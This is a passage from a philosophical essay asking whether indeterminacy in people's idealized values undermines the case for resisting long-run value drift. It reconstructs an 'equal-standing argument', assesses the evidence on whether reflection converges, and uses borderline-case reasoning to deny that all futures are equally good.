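# Whether Indeterminacy in Idealized Values Weakens the Case for Resisting Long-Run Value Drift

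## The argument and the terms it uses

Value drift is change, over generations and from any cause, in what the agents who shape the future care about. Philosophers, economists and writers on the long-term future disagree about whether people alive now have reason to resist it. The usual reason is that later agents who care about different things will make a different future, probably one that is worse by our standards. It is less clear what our standards are, because many people hold that we should value what we would want if we knew more and had thought for longer, which may differ from what we want today. If there is no single fact about what we would then want, it is unclear why present values should have a better claim on the far future than the values of distant descendants. The equal-standing argument is that present values have no better claim.

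### Drift and its causes

About ten thousand years ago, farming began to displace hunting and gathering. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) observes that nobody decided on this change, or on the complex states, widespread slavery and stricter divisions of rank and sex that followed. People's values changed too. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a series of conversations in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a move from forager values to farmer values. Hanson thinks the wealth of the last few centuries has partly reversed this move, so that people now accept hierarchy and obedience at work, as farmers did, but return at home to the promiscuity, democracy, travel and art of foragers.

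Garfinkel is wary of treating drift as the main cause of these changes in values. He thinks they resulted largely from changes in technology and the economy, and he guesses that without those, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. The farming example therefore shows that values can change greatly without anyone choosing the outcome, but it is weaker evidence that they change on their own.

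The definition refers to "the agents who shape the future" because drift can happen without anyone changing their mind. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, distinguishes changes in what an individual wants from changes in how much influence each set of values has. If one group's investments do well, or a rival group loses a war, the balance of influence shifts even if every survivor's values stay the same. Descendant values are those that later agents hold after either kind of drift.

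Hanson's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, the notes to a talk, considers the doubt that human values have changed much at all. People still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, though laws and mission statements have plainly changed. How much drift we find depends largely on how specifically we describe values. Lantz reports Hanson's example of a person who likes a song but would not mind its disappearance as long as people still liked hip hop. Nor would they mind losing hip hop if people still liked music, or even losing music if people still enjoyed something difficult, skilled and expressive. Hanson knows of no principle for choosing which level of description captures our real values. Someone who describes values in the broadest terms will find little drift in history, and the more specific the description, the more drift they will find.

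Three causes of drift need separating, because they bear differently on whether a change deserves respect.

The most flattering of them is reflection, in which people revise their values after learning something or noticing that two of their convictions clash. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Value Deathism*, a short post against complacency about drift, gives the example of moneylending. Our ancestors disapproved of interest, the commenter says, but would probably have changed their minds had they seen how well loans work in a modern economy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who debates Hanson in one of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, thinks that most people of the past would on reflection endorse most of our attitudes, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson answers with a list of changes he expects people of the past would still dislike, including the neglect of the old gods, of family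 lineage and of elders. He also holds that argument is a weak cause of value change, since people mostly go along with the world they find.

Chance accounts for some of the rest. Garfinkel grants that near-random cultural variation can be both important and lasting, as with the division between a mainly Christian Europe and a mainly Muslim Middle East, which has lasted more than a thousand years. Neither argument nor any obvious advantage of one religion in one place produced that division.

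Hanson explains value change mainly by competitive selection. Cultures with successful practices persist, grow and are imitated, and their values spread along with those practices, whether or not anyone judges the values better. He is most confident that our descendants will suit their circumstances, but that leaves open whether we would like them.

Writers disagree about how far values could drift. Tomasik expects our descendants to differ from us, in values as in everything else, about as much as we differ from the mammals of fifty million years ago. He suspects that people who project a growing circle of human compassion into the far future are doing much the same as one of those mammals would if it noticed that tails had been getting longer and projected that trend forward. Garfinkel thinks values would certainly not drift arbitrarily far without further technology, but few people expect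 technology to stop advancing.

### What resisting drift can mean

The mildest way to resist drift is to slow it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, another of Hanson's conversation partners, suggests that people can live with a change of one per cent per generation, even if it adds up to a very different world, but that abrupt replacement alarms them. People also try to bind particular agents to those agents' current values. Tomasik gives marriage vows, corporate bylaws and mission statements as examples, with a mixed record. A more ambitious policy would act on the competition that selects for some values over others. Hanson thinks this would require some form of global governance, which he regards as extremely dangerous and with which we have little experience.

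The extreme case is lock-in, an arrangement that fixes some values or institutions for a very long time. Tomasik considers a world government that would impose one set of goals on every agent. Totalitarian states have tried something similar, with moderate and short-lived success. He thinks it would be more feasible in a society of digital minds, because an authority might edit rebellious impulses out of their code. He compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course, since the ball may roll around for a long time but tends to stay in the hole once it drops in.

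Values can drift a long way before they are locked in, so lock-in and drift are not opposites. Tomasik thinks it plausible that if civilization ever fixes its goals, it will do so after so much drift that present-day people would find those goals almost completely alien. Someone who wants to resist drift may therefore have good reason to oppose a particular lock-in, and even opposing all lock-in is compatible with wanting drift to go more slowly.

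Hardly anyone wants to stop every change. Tomasik calls the resister's aim goal preservation, and he makes an exception for changes the agent approves of given its current goals. A commenter on Nesov's post makes the same exception for himself, because his present values include leaving later decisions to people who have seen what the future is like and thought about it. Resisters oppose drift that comes from chance or selection and that reflection would not have produced. To identify such drift, though, a resister has to say whose reflection is meant and what it would have produced.

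### Idealized values

A person's attitudes at any given moment are partly accidental. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions a book, a documentary, falling in love and indigestion as things that might permanently change a person's heart in a small way. It would be odd if what is valuable relative to someone depended on such accidents. The common remedy is to appeal instead to the attitudes the person would have under better conditions.

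Carlsmith elsewhere calls this view idealizing subjectivism. His formula, slightly rearranged, is that something, X, has intrinsic value relative to an agent, A, if and only if A would hold certain evaluative attitudes toward X after an idealization procedure, and that X has this value *because* A would hold them. Evaluative attitudes include desires, cares, commitments and judgments of worth. An idealization procedure is a specified way of improving someone's attitudes, such as giving them full information, letting them reflect for a very long time, or removing their inconsistencies. Idealized values are the values that a person or group would hold after such a procedure.

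In Carlsmith's formula, "because" means that the idealized attitudes make the thing valuable, so there is no independent fact against which to check whether the procedure came out right. A believer in objective value could accept the rest of the formula, but would say that a fully informed person detects what is already valuable. "Relative to A" means that the value gives A reasons to act. Your idealized values give you reasons, but they give a stranger none unless the stranger shares them or cares about you.

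Carlsmith uses the example of a man called Giovanni to show why people idealize. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs cannot all be right, so he cannot decide whether to buy the suit by consulting his current attitudes. If he had to give up one of the three beliefs, he would give up the belief that the cases are alike. An idealization that removes the inconsistency therefore leaves him free to buy the suit, and this result depends on his own dispositions rather than on someone else's morality.

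### Indeterminacy and ignorance

In a variation on the example, Giovanni would drop the belief that the cases are alike if he reflected after a long talk with his tailor, but would drop the belief that he may buy the suit if he had first spent a month among the families such money helps. Both are recognizable as reflection, and neither involves a false belief. Reflection is path-dependent when its result varies in this way with the order or circumstances in which someone does it.

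There may be a fact about what this Giovanni's idealized values are that nobody has found. Perhaps one of the two routes contains a subtle error that a cleverer observer would spot. In that case we are ignorant of his idealized values. But the two routes may instead be equally good, with nothing about Giovanni that makes one result really his rather than the other. In that case his idealized values are indeterminate, which means that there is no fact about which of several answers is right.

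A rough test for telling ignorance from indeterminacy is whether an observer who knew every fact about Giovanni, including what he would conclude along every possible route, could name the right answer. The observer could if the problem was ignorance, but not if it was indeterminacy, because then there is no right answer. For example, we usually do not know how many hairs a man has, but we could find out by counting. Whether a man with thinning hair is bald may be indeterminate, and counting his hairs would not settle it.

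The difference between ignorance and indeterminacy matters in practice. Someone who doesn't know which idealization is his can assign probabilities to the candidates, look for evidence and expect to do better later. But if his idealized values are indeterminate, no candidate is the true one, so it is a mistake to give one a 70 per cent probability of being true. He may still need a rule for choosing, but a rule for acting under uncertainty is not necessarily the right one. A person can also be unsure whether his idealized values are indeterminate, as most people who have thought about it probably are.

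Indeterminacy also differs from disagreement between people. A single person's idealized values could be indeterminate, while two people whose idealized values are determinate might still want quite different futures. Carlsmith is sceptical that most humans would agree after reflection, and calls robust convergence of that sort a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". If the standard belongs to a whole generation, such disagreement adds the problem of how to combine the members' idealized values into the group's.

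An admissible idealization is an idealized value system that nothing about us rules out as ours. The values a person would have after a blow to the head or brainwashing do not qualify. *V* is the set of our admissible idealizations. Our idealized values are determinate where all members of *V* agree and indeterminate where they disagree. Each member *v* of *V* counts some set of futures, *G(v)*, as acceptable. The shared ground is the intersection of these sets, that is, the futures that every admissible idealization counts as acceptable. It may be large, small or empty, and we cannot infer its size from the fact that our idealized values are indeterminate.

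### A running case

In this case, present people value both bliss and contact with reality. Someone inside an experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users the experiences they would most enjoy, lacks contact with reality because none of the events they experience takes place. Real people disagree about how much this matters. Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, lists the loss of contact with reality among the changes that could each make the future worthless, while some of Carlsmith's friends endorse values that would permit it.

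The example assumes that each person holds both values, so that the case is one of indeterminacy and not merely of disagreement. Everyone now alive wants to be happy, wants the happiness to be about something real, and has never had to rank the two on the scale of a civilization. Reflection can lead them to either of two admissible idealizations. Under Idealization A, contact with reality comes first, and bliss is welcome when it comes with true experience. Under Idealization B, bliss comes first, and contact with reality is welcome when it doesn't reduce bliss.

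Meanwhile, competition favours groups that devote less to enjoyment and to understanding things for their own sake, and more to production, because these groups grow faster than their neighbours. After many generations, the agents who shape the future value only output. They have no objection to happiness, and they find accurate beliefs useful for production, but they would give up either for a small increase in output.

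These descendants are less alien than creatures from another star. In the first conversation in Lantz, the researcher Katja Grace worries about future agents that want only profit. Hanson replies that people already want profit. Grace answers that people want it mainly as a means, and that a world where nothing happened except that a number in a ledger got bigger would lack whatever she cares about. The descendants in the running case have kept something we value as a means but have lost the ends it served.

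### The equal-standing argument

The argument has four premises.

1. The reason to resist drift is that it leads to futures that are worse by the standard with authority for us.
2. That standard is our idealized values, and not our raw attitudes.
3. Our values have many admissible idealizations, which disagree.
4. Descendant values stand no lower than these idealizations.

Therefore present values have no privileged claim on the far future.

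This is a reconstruction. The pieces come from several authors, most of whom had another quarrel in hand.

Premise 1 draws on Nesov's *Value Deathism*, which holds that any change in the values of future agents, sudden or gradual, leads to a future that nobody has shaped to our values and that is much less good than it could have been. Nesov adds that this is a loss even if we cannot prevent it. He was arguing against the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected values to go on evolving as they always had, and Hanson, who thought it acceptable, "if not ideal", for our descendants to depart from our values as we have from our ancestors'. Hanson still holds this position, and in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) he complains that a prominent argument against building superhuman AI implies condemning any descendants who change at all.

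The phrase "*the* reason to resist drift" in Premise 1 is open to objection, since people might also resist drift out of loyalty to a tradition, because they promised their parents, or because upheaval is unpleasant to live through. The argument doesn't cover these reasons, so anyone moved by them can accept its conclusion and still resist drift.

Premise 2 introduces idealization, and without it indeterminacy would not weaken the case for resisting drift. If raw attitudes had the authority, present people could look at the world of output and find that they dislike it, and that would settle the matter. But then Giovanni's attitudes would also have authority as they stand, contradictions included. A believer in objective value rejects premise 2 for a different reason. On this view, drift is bad when it leads away from the truth about value and good when it leads toward it, and what we would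 think after reflection is at best evidence of which way it is leading.

Equal standing does not follow from subjectivism alone, so the argument needs premise 3. We judge by our values, our descendants will judge by theirs, and each generation will come out best by its own standard. But under Carlsmith's formula value is relative to an agent, so this symmetry gives descendant values no authority over *us*. If our idealized values were determinate, we could grant that our descendants will be content with the world of output and still have decisive reason to prevent it. A chess player still wants to win after learning that his opponent does too. Indeterminacy is supposed to change this by leaving us without a single standard of our own. The argument relies on premise 3 for that, and the grounds for the premise need their own assessment. Carlsmith gives several besides path dependence.

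Even if we grant premise 3, premise 4 does not follow, and most of the difficulty lies in this step. A and B are both admissible and they disagree, so neither is uniquely ours. This does not settle whether a third value system that cares only about output is also admissible.

The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. It removes a reason to resist drift, but it does not give anyone a reason to hasten drift or give descendant values a privileged claim. It also does not rest on the fact that the causes of our values could have been different. The same is true of every value that anyone has had or will have, so this fact cannot favour some values over others, although it is sometimes thought to discredit present ones.

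People who accept that idealized values are indeterminate but still want to resist drift have two replies. The first is that drift reduces the shared ground, and so threatens futures that every admissible idealization could have accepted. The second is that indeterminacy is a reason to keep options open, since this preserves option value, the benefit of being able to choose later instead of now.

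### Three ways to support the fourth premise

The boldest claim about descendant values, which we can call the membership version, is that they are themselves an admissible idealization of ours. It is most plausible where drift comes from reflection, since later people who know more and have argued for longer do resemble the improved selves to whom idealizers defer. In the running case, it would mean that, alongside A and B, there is an idealization C that values only output, and that nothing about us rules it out. A defender could point out that we already care about output, and that C follows this concern to its end, as A and B follow others. The obvious worry is that we arrived at C through competition, without any procedure for improving anyone's attitudes. But such a procedure could in principle also lead to C, so a defender of the membership version has to settle whether it matters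 how we actually got there or only where we ended up.

On the no-ranking version, descendant values are not an idealization of ours, but they still rank no lower, because no determinate standard ranks them lower. The running case gives this some support. Idealization A puts contact with reality first, and the producers of the far future have accurate beliefs and live in the actual world. A might therefore rank their joyless factories above a civilization of blissful users of experience machines, whereas B ranks that civilization above every other future. So in at least one comparison, our idealized values do not rank the factories below a future that an admissible idealization recommends. But the no-ranking version requires the same result in every comparison between a future shaped by our values and one shaped by our descendants' values, and one pair of futures does not establish that.

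According to the same-footing version, if reflection does not converge on one answer, then all outcomes are on the same footing, whatever they contain and whoever brings them about. In a comment on Carlsmith's discussion of idealization, Lukas Gloor describes and rejects a wager of this sort that he expects some people to offer. If different procedures of reflection would converge, a person who clings to his current convictions might miss something. If they would not converge, it does not matter what he does, since every outcome is as good as every other. So he should bet on convergence and defer to reflection. Gloor is discussing how far one person should trust a reflective procedure, and the reconstruction extends the second half of the wager to whole generations. With that extension, premise 4 follows without any knowledge of our descendants, and so does the conclusion that a future of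 universal torture is as good as any other.

The no-ranking and same-footing versions are easy to confuse, but they respond differently to a small improvement. Suppose each inhabitant of the world of output gets one extra moment of pleasure, without any loss to anything that A or B cares about. If the world of output was exactly as good as the best future we could have made, the improved version is now better, and we should prefer it to anything our own values recommend. The argument would then support drift rather than indifference. If the two futures were merely unranked, the extra pleasure need not make either one better than the other. Anyone who says that outcomes are "on the same footing" therefore needs to specify whether they mean equally good or unranked.

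Because the versions differ, a reply to one may not answer the others. Showing that a taste for output alone is not an idealization of our values would defeat the membership version but not the no-ranking version, whose defender already accepts the point. Finding one future that A and B both rank above the world of output would refute the same-footing version. It would weaken the no-ranking version only to the extent that resisting drift would help bring that future about. It would not defeat the membership version, because its defender could reply that A and B were never the only ones whose rankings count.

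## Estimating how indeterminate idealized values are

According to premise 3 of the equal-standing argument, our values have many admissible idealizations, which disagree. Giovanni's trouble over the expensive suit makes this believable, but he is a fictional character with a single conflict. To estimate how much indeterminacy real people face, we need to know how wide the range of admissible idealization procedures is and how much their results differ. Carlsmith's arguments mostly concern the first question. The second is partly empirical, and there is little evidence on it.

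### Insight and brainwashing

Some agents would hardly need idealizing. Carlsmith imagines a robot, Clippy, whose programmers wrote the goal of making paperclips into a particular slot in its design. We could give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence, leave the slot alone, and be sure that its values had survived. But we could also read its values directly from the slot, without any idealization procedure. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot. In his view, a person's beliefs, wants and habits of thought are entangled, and the person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so we cannot require the procedure to leave those values unchanged. Anyone who thinks that the brain does store ultimate goals separately should expect less indeterminacy than Carlsmith does.

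We still need grounds for excluding value changes caused by a blow to the head. One test is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could have talked you into anything, the fact that he talked you into egoism means little. But this test would also exclude people's love for their home towns, since they would have loved a different town had they grown up there. The test also misses influences that work only because of their content. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, and you, an altruist, learn that it would convert you too. You might call the book brainwashing today, but after reading it you would call it a glimpse of a better way to live. Neither judgment settles whether your idealization procedure should include the book, because each is based on the values in question.

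In another of Carlsmith's examples, people who spend time in experience machines come to regard that time as the highest good, because the machines give their brains such strong reward signals. These signals are the same kind as those that accompany travel, good food or love. If our reflection includes a session in the machine, we will probably arrive at Idealization B, which puts bliss first. We are more likely to arrive at Idealization A, which puts contact with reality first, if we skip the session. A defender of B can say that people who refuse the machine do not know what they are ranking, and a defender of A can reply that the session creates an addiction.

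### Three ways to fix the procedure

We might look for a procedure whose authority does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive candidate, since it would at least remove ordinary mistakes, such as caring about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that present-day Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe explains that it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Present-day Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a dreadful mistake. Present-day Joe cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has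 seen something precious or has come to hold values alien to his own.

The indeterminacy arises because there may be many possible galaxy Joes. If only one were possible, his strangeness would be a reason to hesitate but not a sign of indeterminacy. Even if every candidate eventually learns everything, those who learn it in different orders may end up with different values. Information also does not settle conflicts between ends. If nothing we know about the world settles whether to rank bliss above contact with reality, it is hard to see which further fact would. The candidates would need some other method, such as reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. That method leaves open how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition. Scientists can favour simple theories if simple theories tend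 to be true, but idealizing subjectivists do not believe there is an independent truth about value that simplicity could help them find.

A subjectivist may prefer to let each person's actual attitudes fix the procedure. If you trust empathy and a calm mood, your idealized self has both. But people can be as undecided about how to reflect as about what to want. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. He imagines that Bob wants to settle his values through a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different moral views negotiate and vote. The kind of parliament Bob sets up might depend on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he read certain books, and so might his answer if we ask him which version best expresses his real plan.

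Even a person with a firm preference for one procedure for idealizing their values need not treat that preference as final. If they discover that the procedure would make them give up something they cherish, they can reasonably count that against it. Other people might choose a procedure that ends inquiry early and leaves them permanently deceived. We might want to say that they would choose differently if they were wiser.

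That reply appeals to idealized attitudes, so we need a procedure for finding out what those are. Carlsmith thinks it is too easy a test to require only that a person approve of the procedure after going through it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful, because they would now think paperclips are important. Adding more checks does not solve the problem, because any stopping point seems arbitrary. If ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years, and ten more copies examine each step, we can still ask why not use a hundred copies or a billion years.

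These arguments make it doubtful that any procedure has special authority. But they do not establish premise 3, which also requires that sensible procedures lead to different values. If they led to the same values, a possibility Carlsmith acknowledges, it would not matter which one we chose.

### Whether the reason for idealizing narrows the choice

If we knew why idealized attitudes deserve authority, we might be able to tell which idealization procedures give them that authority. The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Why idealize?* (2005) that subjectivists have trouble finding a reason for this authority. Another philosopher, David Sobel, sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

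Enoch's main example is a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery, because the time does not depend on what your watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, whatever it showed would be right, and you would have no such reason to check. Believers in objective value can similarly defend careful reflection as a way to track what is valuable, but subjectivists cannot, since on their view the idealized attitudes make things valuable. Subjectivists might reply that idealizing gives more plausible results, but Enoch thinks a theory needs more in its favour than plausible results, which many theories could match. They might also point out that we trust our desires more when we can vividly imagine their objects. Enoch answers that this practice assumes an independent truth about value, which vivid imagination helps us track. He concedes that subjectivists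 are in a better position if they admit to revising our ordinary understanding of value.

If Enoch is right, an unrevised subjectivism gives us no good reason to pick one procedure over another. Defenders of the equal-standing argument cannot easily use this to support premise 3, because Enoch also holds that such subjectivists have no reason to move from actual desires to idealized ones. That undermines premise 2, and without premise 2 indeterminacy would not weaken the case for resisting drift.

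Sobel replies that subjectivists do have a reason to idealize. He is writing about well-being but believes his reply extends to reasons for action. He says that when we want something because we have a false picture of it, we want it as we imagine it, not as it is. Idealization corrects the picture, including our idea of what an option would be like to experience. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first taste. They can design the test without any view about which flavour should win.

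Sobel's reason for idealizing, that it gives people a more accurate picture of their options, helps us choose between procedures. It rules out a blow to the head and any procedure that leaves a person deceived. With the egoist novel, we can ask whether it gives readers a truer sense of what selfish and generous lives are like or changes them in some other way. This is more guidance than Carlsmith's examples alone provide, and it shrinks the set *V* of our admissible idealizations.

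Sobel's reply probably does not shrink *V* to one member. He recalls his own earlier objection that nobody could form an accurate picture of all their possible first kisses, because someone who has had many kisses can no longer experience one as a first kiss. The experience machine may present the same difficulty. Without a session we lack an accurate picture of its bliss, and after one we may no longer see ordinary life as we did. A person could also picture both futures accurately and still be undecided. The ice-cream test works because everyone accepts that enjoyment decides which flavour wins, but A and B disagree about whether enjoyment should decide, so Sobel's reply leaves room for both. Enoch maintains in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the original problem remains.

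### The case for and against convergence

People who expect values to converge on reflection can point to how much we already agree on. Almost everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, and many apparent moral disputes are disputes about facts. Two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, may only predict different effects. Over the last few centuries, attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have also moved in a direction most people now approve of. Perhaps, with more time and better advice, the remaining differences would disappear.

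MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against expecting this in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will aim at what is best. They point out that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what they are for. This agreement is likely to weaken as technology lets people pursue their ultimate ends more directly. For example, someone who wants pleasure and someone who wants their preferences satisfied both benefit from good health. But if the first person could pursue pleasure much further, they might end up in a state of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

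Pressure may also explain some of the present agreement. In 1890, after the US federal government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also not yet done much moral reflection. Forethought compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. After ten metres they are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

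The comparison explains how people who agree now could diverge later, but it assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. If reflection mainly removes mistakes that everyone can recognize, people might end up closer together than they began. Whether they do depends on how much is left to settle once those mistakes are gone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think idealized values would still be highly indeterminate if there are no objective moral truths. An objectively correct way of idealizing would make people's values converge, but someone who doubts there are objective moral truths has little reason to believe in one. Without it, there are "free parameters", which are choices that neither the facts nor consistency can settle. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, what kinds of brain or other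 physical structure produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. People who aren't classical utilitarians will have to decide how to trade one good off against another, and whether twice as much of a good is twice as valuable. The idealizing procedure also has free parameters, such as how much consistency matters and how far reflection may carry someone from their starting point.

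Some of these choices are freer than others. Research might settle which brains produce a given experience most efficiently, but it would not settle which experience is best if, as antirealists hold, there is no fact about that beyond people's attitudes.

The essay is mainly about whether different people would converge, but premise 3 is about whether our own idealized values are determinate. The argument from free parameters still supports premise 3, because one person may set the same parameter differently on different routes. The argument would fail only if something about that person fixed every parameter in advance.

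MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a very demanding standard for convergence. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would secure most of the value we could achieve, so small remaining disagreements may lose much of that value. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept every free parameter on their list and still call the result near-agreement.

The two authors do not rule out convergence. They think that broad convergence among humans, aliens and AIs, or almost no convergence, is more likely than convergence among humans alone. Shared human preferences seem to them too weak to pick out such a precise target. If anything made people converge, it would be something like the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, which might make other beings converge too. Someone who finds either of these influences plausible should give real weight to convergence.

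### What people do when they reflect

Experiments on professional philosophers provide some evidence about how far people's conclusions depend on the route they take to reach them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral cases in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. Some were versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, you can save five people by diverting a runaway vehicle onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the vehicle's path. Other cases paired drunk driving that kills someone with the same driving that happens to do no harm, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer them your own.

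All the groups showed order effects of similar size. For example, participants were more likely to judge the switch and footbridge cases alike if they saw the footbridge case first. The order also influenced whether philosophers later accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means of saving others as worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This is path dependence on a small scale, because the order of the cases affects a person's judgments and the person then adopts a principle that fits them. The two researchers later called the result about principles tentative and highly dependent on context, since order affected philosophers' endorsement of some principles but not of one about acts and omissions.

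*Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a later experiment that did more to encourage reflection. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half the participants, chosen at random, were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. Everyone rated two runaway-vehicle cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

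Participants also chose between a safe and a risky rescue programme. In one version, a disease threatened 800 people. One programme would save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Another version described the same outcomes by how many people would die. People generally prefer the safe programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

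Order and wording substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, no less than they affected those of other academics. The delay and the instructions to reflect did not reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, said they already had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on the issues in question. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

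These results do not measure indeterminacy. Fifteen seconds is very short compared with the long reflection that idealizers imagine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also chose influences that they assumed philosophers would reject on reflection. A person who learned that order had swayed them might correct for it, in which case the experiment would have revealed an error rather than a second admissible idealization.

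Still, order effects may be hard to correct. Suppose a philosopher learns that she judged the switch and footbridge cases alike because she saw the footbridge case first. She now knows that she might have judged them differently, but not which judgment to keep. If further reflection would lead her to the same answer whichever case she had seen first, the order effect was only a temporary mistake. Otherwise, the order may have helped determine her values. We can't tell from the experiment which is true, but it does give us less reason to hope that training and ordinary care are enough to make our conclusions independent of the path our reflection takes.

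Survey evidence is even further from ideal reflection. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, as evidence that societies generally shift from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to self-expression as they grow richer and more industrial. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) uses data from the same survey to study how values diverge. A general shift is compatible with divergence, since countries can move in the same direction at different speeds and so grow further apart.

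We cannot infer from cross-country surveys of values whether idealized values would diverge. Respondents report the values they have now, and these change with wealth, institutions and pressure to conform as well as with reflection. Countries may also differ because people in one lack information that people in the other have. And a lasting difference between two countries would be disagreement rather than indeterminacy.

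A more informative experiment would follow people who began with similar values and spent years reflecting. They would learn the same things in different orders, then study the routes that had led others to different conclusions. If their differences shrank, that would be evidence of convergence. If the differences persisted after everyone had corrected their factual mistakes, premise 3 would look stronger. The experiment would still fall short of ideal reflection, but it would test the effect of the route more directly than the existing experiments or surveys do.

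### A scale of indeterminacy

We can roughly measure how indeterminate our values are by taking pairs of futures that our choices could affect and asking how often members of *V* rank them differently, with trivial differences counting for little. The number of admissible idealizations is a poor measure, because a thousand of them might differ only in the weight they give to music relative to sport, while two might differ on every important choice. The three points below are reference points on the scale this gives.

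| Point on the scale | How members of *V* rank futures | What would place us there |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | They agree on nearly all important pairs and differ only in detail. | Different orders and methods of reflection lead to similar values, and the remaining gaps shrink as reflection continues. |
| Moderate spread | They agree on many important pairs but disagree about how to rank some central ends. | The route affects which of our present ends takes priority, and the difference survives a careful study of the other routes. |
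| Near-total spread | For almost any important pair, some members prefer one future and some prefer the other. | Small changes in the route lead to unrelated ends, and nothing about us rules the results out. |

The running case lies at moderate spread, since A and B share both ends and disagree only about which comes first.

Moderate spread is also the best estimate for real people, though the evidence for it is not strong. Values would converge only if something settled the conflicts that full information leaves open, and nobody has identified what would. The order-effect experiments make it a little harder to assume that careful thought would settle them. Near-total spread would require *V* to include some very strange value systems. The easiest way to include them is to accept any procedure that people approve of after going through it, but a brainwashed person's approval does not make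 the result admissible. Sobel's requirement of an accurate picture excludes some of these procedures, and Carlsmith himself doubts that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks.

The estimate also depends on which futures we compare. Our idealized values probably come close to converging on whether to cure a common disease, because health serves many different ends. They probably diverge more over futures in which people have the technology to pursue a single end almost without limit. Long-run value drift could affect which of those futures comes about, so today's agreement on ordinary goods is a poor guide to how much indeterminacy matters for value drift.

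## Testing whether indeterminacy puts all futures on a level

At moderate spread, the members of *V* agree about many important pairs of futures and disagree about others. Defenders of the equal-standing argument therefore need to explain why disagreement about some pairs should affect our judgment of the rest. On the same-footing version of premise 4, it affects our judgment of every pair, and on the no-ranking version, it affects every comparison between a future shaped by our values and one shaped by our descendants' values.

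### What borderline cases leave settled

Suppose that some acceptable uses of the word "bald" draw the line at 10,000 hairs and others at 40,000. A man with 25,000 hairs is bald on some uses and not on others, and there is no fact about which use is right. But on every acceptable use, a man with no hair is bald and a man with 100,000 hairs is not. As Carlsmith remarks, there really are bald people, even though it is indeterminate exactly who qualifies. Concluding from the disagreement between A and B that all futures are equally good would be the same mistake as concluding from the borderline man that everyone is equally bald.

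The comparison makes agreement look easier than it is. Baldness depends mostly on one quantity, so people who draw the line in different places can still agree about which of two men has less hair. Futures differ in many ways, and members of *V* can disagree about how to order them. "Athletic" is a closer match. There may be no fact about whether a champion sprinter is more athletic than a champion weightlifter, because nothing settles how to weigh speed against strength. But both are more athletic than someone who gets out of breath climbing stairs.

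Carlsmith reasons this way about himself. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would try to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as they could. They may disagree about the importance of things he cannot yet conceive of, but none of the remotely plausible ones wants him to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake. He adds that people who are unsure which voting procedure to use can still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly.

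He allows that a few of his idealized selves might have eccentric aims. If even one admissible idealization favoured helium, the members of *V* would no longer all agree that a helium universe is worse than the alternatives. We could reply that the eccentric idealization is not admissible, or that the others outweigh it, but the second reply needs a rule for choosing when idealizations disagree.

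Even near-total indeterminacy in idealized values would not show that all futures are equally good. Almost every important pair of futures would then be unranked, which is not the same as being equally good.

### A third future in the running case

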